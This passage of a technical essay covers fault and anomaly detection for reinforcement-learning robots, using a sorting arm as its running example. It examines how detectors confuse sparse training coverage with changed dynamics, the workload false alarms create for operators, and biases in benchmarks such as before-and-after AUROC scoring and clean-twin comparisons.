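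One of those assumptions is that the dynamics never change, so the agent treats every unknown state as a discovery. If a slipping gear threw the sorting arm into a posture it had never reached, the agent would treat that posture as unexplored and averagely promising, and keep exploring. That reaction is appropriate at the far bin, but not when a worn gear caused the new posture.

### Keeping the agent near its data

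The engineer can also leave the detector alone and change the policy so that the arm avoids regions with little training data. Jing and Boularias's planner does this by penalizing plans whose predicted states look unfamiliar. Besides improving results on the cloth task, the penalty brought a simulated rope closer to its target shape, reducing the average distance from 1.39 to 1.01. On a task with small loose particles, the distance fell only from 0.391 to 0.362.

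Results varied a great deal with the weight of the penalty. On the cloth task, the distance was 5.4 with a weight of 0.25, 8.2 with 0.375 and 6.1 with 0.5. On the particle task, a weight of 0.125 gave worse results than no penalty. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, so some of this variation may be chance. Jing and Boularias suggest that a heavy penalty outweighs the goal, and they list the bias against unseen states as a limitation of their method.

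They didn't measure false alarms, but the formula gives an estimate. If the arm goes back to spending 2% of its steps in sparse regions, the overall false-alarm rate returns to 0.11%. The local rate at the far bin stays at 5% however long the arm operates, because it never collects the data that would reduce it. Practice elsewhere may not help much. When Onoda and colleagues excluded from training the transitions in which a given mechanic operated, the model predicted that mechanic about as badly as it did without any updates.

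Avoiding a region also hides faults that occur only there. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) calls a change dormant when the deployed policy never visits the state-action pairs it affects. The recordings from before and after the change then have the same distribution, so no monitor can find a difference in them. If the sorting arm's elbow fails only at full stretch, the arm will appear healthy until the foreman moves the bin and the arm has to reach that far. The operator may want to check for such a fault earlier, with a slow test reach while nobody is waiting for parts.

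### Asking a person

Haider and colleagues suggest handing control to a human operator when PEDM raises an alarm. The operator can check things the detector has no access to, for example by listening to the motor, feeling whether the elbow is hot, or asking the foreman if anyone has moved a bin. This also solves the problem of absorbed faults, because if she finds the arm healthy, the engineer can safely add the new transitions to the training data and use them to set a threshold for that region.

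The main problem is the time she spends checking alarms. Suppose the arm runs 100 episodes a day and each check takes ten minutes. In the example above, the arm stops about 20 times a day before it starts exploring, so the checks take about three hours and 20 minutes. Once it explores, it stops about 87 times a day, and the checks would take about 14 and a half hours.

Long before that, the operator will probably start to dismiss alarms without checking. This is not unreasonable when 86 out of 87 are false. But if she ignores 80% of them and can't tell which ones matter, she will on average miss four out of five faults, even if the detector catches every one. Engineers who compare detectors by speed alone can easily overlook this. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares detectors on groups of agents that learn together. The detector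 that reacted sooner to a change in the reward also raised hundreds of alarms before and after the change, which the paper concludes makes it hard to use in practice.

Showing the coverage with each alarm would help the operator decide where to look first. In 1,000 episodes with 20% of steps in sparse regions, only about 16 healthy episodes would contain a false alarm at a well-covered pair. If all ten faults showed up at well-covered pairs, ten of the 26 episodes with such an alarm would contain a real fault. The operator could check those 26 episodes immediately and review the rest in batches, by region. One inspection could then clear an afternoon of reaches for the far bin, so her workload would depend on how many new regions the arm enters, not how many steps it spends there.

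### When the cause matters

If the arm stops at every alarm, it may not need to identify the cause. Domberg and Schildbach see a large error as a sign that the policy is in a situation it can't handle, which is a good reason to stop whether or not a motor has failed. Zollicoffer and colleagues partly agree. They say that flagging the far side of the door was technically correct, because the agent hadn't learned about it, but wasn't always what the designer wanted. A false stop usually wastes a few minutes, while a robot that acts on a wrong prediction can break something or hurt someone.

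This argument is strongest for a machine that should stay within its routine and weaker for an arm that is supposed to explore, because if the arm stops at every unfamiliar state, it can't collect the data that would make those states familiar. Slowing down might be better, since it limits the damage from a wrong prediction and still gives the arm a transition to learn from.

The cause of an alarm matters much more when the alarm leads to a repair. If a technician took the elbow apart after every alarm, and each job took a day, she would spend 86 days on healthy arms for every fault she found.

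The cause of an alarm also determines what the engineer should do with the old data when she retrains the model. If the arm has only entered a new region, she should keep all the old transitions and add the new ones. If the elbow's response has shifted by 0.5, the old transitions are wrong for the current arm, and a plain average of 400 old visits and 100 new ones would still be off by 0.4. But if she discards the old data after every alarm, the model loses accuracy at the near bins each time the arm explores somewhere else.

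Pooling fault reports from many machines also pools their false alarms. Suppose a manufacturer collects alarms from 1,000 sorting arms to decide whether a batch of motors is defective. If its customers all rearrange their benches before the Christmas rush, the arms will start reaching for unfamiliar places in the same week, and the resulting false alarms will look like a wave of elbow failures.

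## Testing whether a detector confuses the two causes

The manufacturer could have predicted the Christmas alarms by testing a few healthy arms in unfamiliar places before selling the rest. A test of whether a detector confuses thin coverage with changed dynamics has to vary the two separately, which gives four combinations to test.

| | Original dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Covered pairs | Routine work with a healthy arm | A failed motor in a familiar posture |
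| Sparse pairs | A healthy arm at the far bin | A failed motor at the far bin |

Alarms in the left column are false and alarms in the right column are correct. A detector that confuses the causes has a high alarm rate in the bottom left cell.

### Building the cells in a simulator

With a simulator, each state-action pair can contribute one score to each of the four cells. The engineer saves a simulated state, picks an action and runs one step twice with the same random numbers, once with the original physics and once with a weaker elbow motor. To vary coverage, she trains two copies of the detector. She trains one on all the recordings. For the other, she replaces every transition near the chosen pairs with one from elsewhere.

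She could instead look for pairs that the training data happened to miss, but those may also be harder to predict for other reasons. If all the sparse pairs were grasps and all the covered ones were free movements, the test would mix up thin coverage with the difficulty of predicting contact. Removing data changes the coverage without changing the physics of each pair.

She should also check that the fault changes the outcome at the chosen pairs, because a weak elbow motor makes no difference to a command that only turns the wrist. The gap between the two simulated outcomes is the size of the shift at each pair. A tester can use this number, which an operator never has, to report how large a shift must be before the detector catches it.

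The main results are the alarm rates in the four cells, with the threshold set as it would be in deployment. The rates in the two unchanged cells are false-alarm rates, and the rates in the two changed cells are powers. AUROC is also useful if she calculates it separately for covered and sparse pairs, so that each changed case is compared with unchanged cases that have similar coverage. If the detector can return "too little data to say", she should count those results separately, since they are neither alarms nor all-clears.

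In the sparse, unchanged cell, it takes at least 59 independent trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the detector's false-alarm rate is below 5%, even if it raises no false alarms. Neighbouring steps of one episode don't count as independent trials.

Low power in the sparse, changed cell isn't necessarily a defect. Where training data are missing altogether, a detector's power can't exceed its false-alarm rate without assumptions about the dynamics, as the argument about the two arms shows. But if the alarm rate is high in both sparse cells, the detector is mostly responding to thin coverage.

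### How a good AUROC can hide false alarms

In this invented example, one detector uses the raw prediction error and the other discounts errors where coverage is thin. Both raise an alarm when the score is above 2. For each combination of coverage and change, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The raw detector's average score is 0 for covered, unchanged pairs, 3 for sparse, unchanged pairs, 3 for covered, changed pairs and 4 for sparse, changed pairs. The discounted detector's averages, in the same order, are 0, 0, 3 and 1.

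| | Raw error | Discounted error |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms, covered and unchanged | 2% | 2% |
| Alarms, sparse and unchanged | 84% | 2% |
| Alarms, covered and changed | 84% | 84% |
| Alarms, sparse and changed | 98% | 16% |
| Overall AUROC, 2% of unchanged steps sparse | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Overall AUROC, 50% of unchanged steps sparse | 0.81 | 0.87 |

For two bell curves like these, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

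where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores with and without a change, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The overall AUROC averages this over the pairs of cells, weighted by how often each pair occurs. The table assumes that half of the changed steps are sparse, because the fault throws the arm into unfamiliar postures.

In a typical benchmark, where the healthy arm rarely leaves its routine, the raw detector easily scores best, with an overall false-alarm rate of only about 4%. But it raises an alarm on a healthy arm at the far bin exactly as often as on a broken arm at a near bin, so the AUROC between those two cells is 0.5.

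The discounted detector scores lower because it misses most faults in sparse regions, and the benchmark contains many such faults but hardly any of the false alarms that the detector prevents. The ranking reverses once more than about a third of the unchanged steps are sparse. Someone who picks a detector by its overall AUROC is therefore relying on the benchmark's mix of steps, which may be very different from the mix on their own machine.

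### Comparing scores before and after a fault

Benchmarks in this field usually start an episode normally, inject a fault partway through and leave it on until the end. They label the steps before the fault as normal and the rest as anomalous. Danesh and Fern calculate the AUROC within each run and average over runs. Nasvytis and colleagues inject each anomaly at a random step and label the steps in the same way.

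In this design, every anomalous step comes later than every normal step of the same episode. Suppose the sorting arm always moves freely at first and grasps a part at the end. Grasps are hard to predict, so prediction error rises at the end of even healthy episodes. If a harmless fault begins halfway through, the benchmark still counts the larger errors during the grasp as successful detections.

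A detector that ignored the robot and used the step number as its score would have an AUROC of 1 within every run, because the anomalous steps come after the normal ones. Choosing the moment of the fault at random doesn't change this order. Pooling the steps from many runs before calculating the AUROC helps a little, but if the fault is equally likely to start at any point, the detector's AUROC is still 5/6, or about 0.83.

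The bias can also be in the opposite direction, as it was for the baselines that scored below chance in Haider and colleagues' Cartpole tests.

### A clean twin for every faulty run

OOD-RL-Bench, the benchmark that Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, removes this bias by pairing each faulty run with a fault-free run that starts from the same random seed. If the fault begins at step 166, the benchmark compares the two runs' scores at each step after 166. A detector that output only the step number would give both runs the same score at each step, so its benchmark result would be exactly 0.5.

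The demonstration used LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently, with one trained policy, eight detectors and nine kinds of anomaly. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 clean episodes and tested it on 20 faulty ones per anomaly. They also labelled the later steps of clean runs as anomalous, although nothing had happened, and calculated the AUROC for these false labels.

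| Detector | Before against after | False labels on clean runs | Against the clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| PEDM | 0.94 | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.87 |

The Lyapunov detector measures how quickly nearby paths of the system move apart. It looked almost as good as PEDM by the usual comparison, but nearly all of its apparent performance came from scores that rise during any LunarLander episode. PEDM's AUROC also fell, but it still ranked first of the eight detectors.

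Keeping the usual design and subtracting whatever the detector scores above chance on clean runs can remove too much. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the part due to drift and the part due to the fault don't simply add up. Mittag and colleagues report the adjusted figure as a diagnostic but don't use it for their ranking. For PEDM it would be between 0.75 and 0.80, well below the 0.87 from the twin comparison.

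A detector can have a high AUROC against the twin and still raise its alarm late. When the fault multiplied every change of state by a constant, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 but took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score from held-out clean data, and most scores under the fault were higher than the twin's but still below that threshold. A tester who reported only the AUROC would recommend a detector that raises no alarm for most of the episode.

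### Fifteen detectors on six tasks

Mittag and colleagues then used the benchmark for a much larger comparison, in which they introduced ACTI. They tested fifteen detectors on LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated walking or running robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. For each task they trained ten policies from different random seeds, and they repeated the whole procedure for each policy, including fitting and calibrating the detectors. They chose the strength of each disturbance by how much it altered the data, before looking at any detector's results, so that they couldn't favour a method by picking strengths that suited it.

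They again labeled steps in clean runs as "before" or "after" a fault, although no run had one. Eight of the fifteen detectors gave the two groups significantly different scores. These included PEDM and ACTI, even though ACTI corrects for the normal score at each time step. A significant difference can be small, but it means a before-and-after comparison would have credited these detectors with some detections they never made.

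The usual design can also exaggerate the benefit of a new idea. In a pilot with one policy and before-and-after scoring, including the action in the model seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. With clean twins and ten policies per task, the gain was 0.01.

The main ranking covers four disturbances, averaged over all six tasks. The third column gives the share of clean steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps.

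| Detector | AUROC against the twin | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 24.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% |
| Occupancy score | 0.862 | 35.0% |

ACTI's lead over PEDM was largest for weak disturbances (0.923 against 0.827 at the weakest level) and almost disappeared for strong ones. ACTI was also about 127 times faster to compute, which matters if the detector has to run inside a robot's control loop.

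The ranking is weaker evidence about detecting changed dynamics than it seems. Three of the four disturbances alter only the recorded observations, while the simulated machine moves as before: one adds noise, one sets some values to zero and one shifts the readings to a new range. Only the fourth, a stuck actuator, changes the dynamics. An operator would also want to know about a broken sensor, but sensor faults may be easier to detect. When Danesh and Fern averaged over their four detectors, the AUROC for sensor faults was between 0.92 and 0.96 on each of seven tasks, while for changed dynamics it was between 0.77 and 0.83.

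Mittag and colleagues left other dynamics shifts out of the main ranking because they could not control the shifts' strength on every task. On some robots, for example, strong shifts made the simulation numerically unstable. They do report results for the tasks where the shifts worked, and those results are closer to what an operator with a suspect motor needs.

### Clean runs that stay close to home

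Almost every detector in this study raised alarms on about 5% of steps in clean runs. This result is mainly a check on the calibration, because Mittag and colleagues set the thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from other clean runs. The rate is also high for an operator, at about 25 alarms in a 500-step episode.

Those alarms also affect the reported delays. Mittag and colleagues measure the delay from the start of the fault to the first score above the threshold, whatever caused that score. ACTI took 11 steps on average and PEDM 12.5. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would take about 20. The reported delays are therefore short partly because ordinary false alarms happened to come soon after the fault.

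The 5% false-alarm rate is also very weak evidence about exploration. The policies were frozen, and during evaluation they took random actions on 5% of steps or, in the tasks with continuous commands, added slight noise. Each detector monitored the policy whose runs it had been fitted to. The clean twins therefore kept mostly to familiar pairs, and the sparse, unchanged cell of the two-by-two test stayed nearly empty. A false-alarm rate averages over the pairs the agent visits, so a detector with an alarm rate of 84% in that cell could still have passed with 5% overall.

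The study already has the materials for a partial remedy. An engineer could fit a detector to one of the ten policies and run it on the other nine, on the same task and with no fault, so that every alarm would be false. She could then sort the steps by coverage and see how the alarm rate rises as coverage falls. She could also raise the share of random actions from 5% to 20% and then 50%, again with no fault, and plot the alarm rate against that share.

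A frozen policy also makes detectors that ignore the action look better than they are. In the ranking, ACTI without actions comes close to the full version. Mittag and colleagues point out that their policies do nearly the same thing each time in a given state, so the action adds little information. But a model without actions learns what usually follows each state under the current policy. Suppose the sorting arm moves left from some posture nine times in ten and right the tenth time, and a policy update then swaps the proportions. The training data cover both movements well and the motors are healthy, but a model without actions still predicts that the arm will go left, so its errors rise. These tests could not reveal this kind of false alarm because none of them changed the policy.

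### When the fault moves the agent

A detector can also confuse the causes in the other direction. When a real fault pushes the machine into unfamiliar states, the benchmark counts the alarm as a correct detection even if the detector responded only to the unfamiliar states and not to the change in dynamics.

The clean twin doesn't prevent this, because it matches the faulty run in time, but their states diverge after the fault begins. Mittag and colleagues intended this divergence, since an operator cares about the consequences of a fault as well as the fault itself. But they warn against reading too much into the highest AUROC for the stuck actuator on LunarLander, 0.92, which came from a density estimate that uses only the states and has no model of what an action should do. They attribute its success to how quickly the fault displaced the spacecraft.

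One such detector, the occupancy score in the larger study, never uses the outcome of an action, yet it reached 0.862, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. On Breakout it outscored PEDM, 0.878 to 0.805. Some of its success comes from the corrupted sensor readings, which make the recorded states look unfamiliar even when the machine hasn't moved anywhere unusual.

That complication does not arise in the results for scaled dynamics, where the fault multiplies every change of state. These results compare PEDM with the Mahalanobis distance of the current state from the clean data, a measure that uses neither actions nor outcomes.

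| Task | Distance from clean states | PEDM |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Breakout | 0.84 | 0.73 |

On Acrobot and LunarLander, the states alone were almost uninformative, so PEDM must have detected something in the transitions. PEDM's original tests showed the same pattern on Cartpole. On Breakout, the distance did better than PEDM, and the AUROC cannot show how many of PEDM's detections were due to the altered dynamics.

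### Resetting to familiar states

A simulator lets an engineer control for displacement directly. She takes the states and actions from a clean run, loads each state into the simulator with the fault switched on, and runs the recorded action for one step. Because every step starts from a clean state, the fault affects each outcome but cannot carry the arm into new states over time. A measure based only on the current state and action would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 against the original clean run, so any AUROC above that must come from the outcomes.

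She can run the opposite control with the same tools by loading the states and actions from the faulty run into the healthy simulator. The arm then takes the odd postures that the fault produced, but its elbow works. Suppose the detector raised an alarm on 90% of steps in the original faulty run, 85% with a healthy elbow in the same postures, and only 20% with a faulty elbow in familiar postures. Most of its apparent ability to detect the fault then came from displacement. These two controls, together with the original clean and faulty runs, fill the four cells again, this time with the sparse pairs that a real fault would produce.

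The controls suit detectors that evaluate one transition at a time. A detector that uses a longer sequence of states would get an artificial one, because the simulator jumps back to the clean path after each step. For those detectors, the engineer could let the fault run for a few steps between resets and accept a little displacement from the clean path.

Without resets, she can look at the first few steps after the fault begins. The first faulty transition always starts from a state that the healthy machine reached, so displacement can't explain an alarm there. If the AUROC starts near 0.5 and climbs only as the faulty run moves away from its twin, the detector is probably responding to displacement. A slow climb could also mean that the fault grows gradually, as a worn bearing might, so she should use a fault that begins at full strength.

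A real arm can return to a familiar posture, though it can't jump to a saved state. The engineer can imitate a weak motor in software by reducing the elbow commands by a third after the log has recorded them. The detector then gets the same data it would get from a motor with two-thirds of its strength. She can switch the fault off before each return.

Danesh and Fern took the milder precaution of avoiding faults that make the machine fall or crash soon afterwards, because those would be trivial to detect. This excludes the most extreme displacement, but the machine can still drift into unfamiliar states, and they don't measure how far it drifts.

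### How other benchmarks count false alarms

False-alarm figures from different studies are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Study | What the figure counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | Share of fault-free steps with an alarm | 7% to 20% |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Share of fault-free episodes with an alarm | 1%, as a target |
| Mittag and colleagues | Share of fault-free steps with an alarm | about 5%, set by calibration |

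The per-episode target is much stricter than it looks. If steps are independent, a 1% chance of any false alarm in a 200-step episode corresponds to about 0.005% per step, which is a thousandth of the 5% in the last row.

Danesh and Fern call their false-alarm rate of around 10% quite large for practical use and say it needs to improve by orders of magnitude. They measured it on the trained policy's ordinary behaviour, so it would probably be higher for an agent that explores.

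Nasvytis and colleagues set their threshold on held-out episodes so that 1% of clean ones would raise an alarm. Their main results give the AUROC and the detection time, which is the average number of steps before the detector flags an episode. Detection time needs to be read alongside a measured false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every episode at the first step would have the best possible time. Two general-purpose change detectors that they tested on the Reacher arm behaved similarly, usually raising an alarm within the first few steps, with an AUROC of about 0.51.

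Their new test scenarios include a useful control. The simulated noise is present at the same strength throughout the episode, and at the chosen moment it becomes correlated from one step to the next, or across every second step. A detector therefore cannot succeed just by detecting the sudden appearance of noise. PEDM, which judges each transition separately, was often close to chance in these scenarios.

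*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) aimed for a detector that uses much less computation. It has no forward model and doesn't take actions as input. For each coordinate of the state, it calculates the average over a short window and the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones, then checks whether this pair of numbers is unusual. The headline results are an accuracy about five percentage points higher than that of strong existing methods and a roughly 600-fold reduction in computation, neither of which is a false-alarm rate.

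Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that a large shift in the average may signal changed dynamics, and they give a change in the agent's actions as one example. By the definitions used here, a change in actions is a visitation shift, which can also move the average. For example, the average angle of a healthy elbow changes when the foreman moves the bin.
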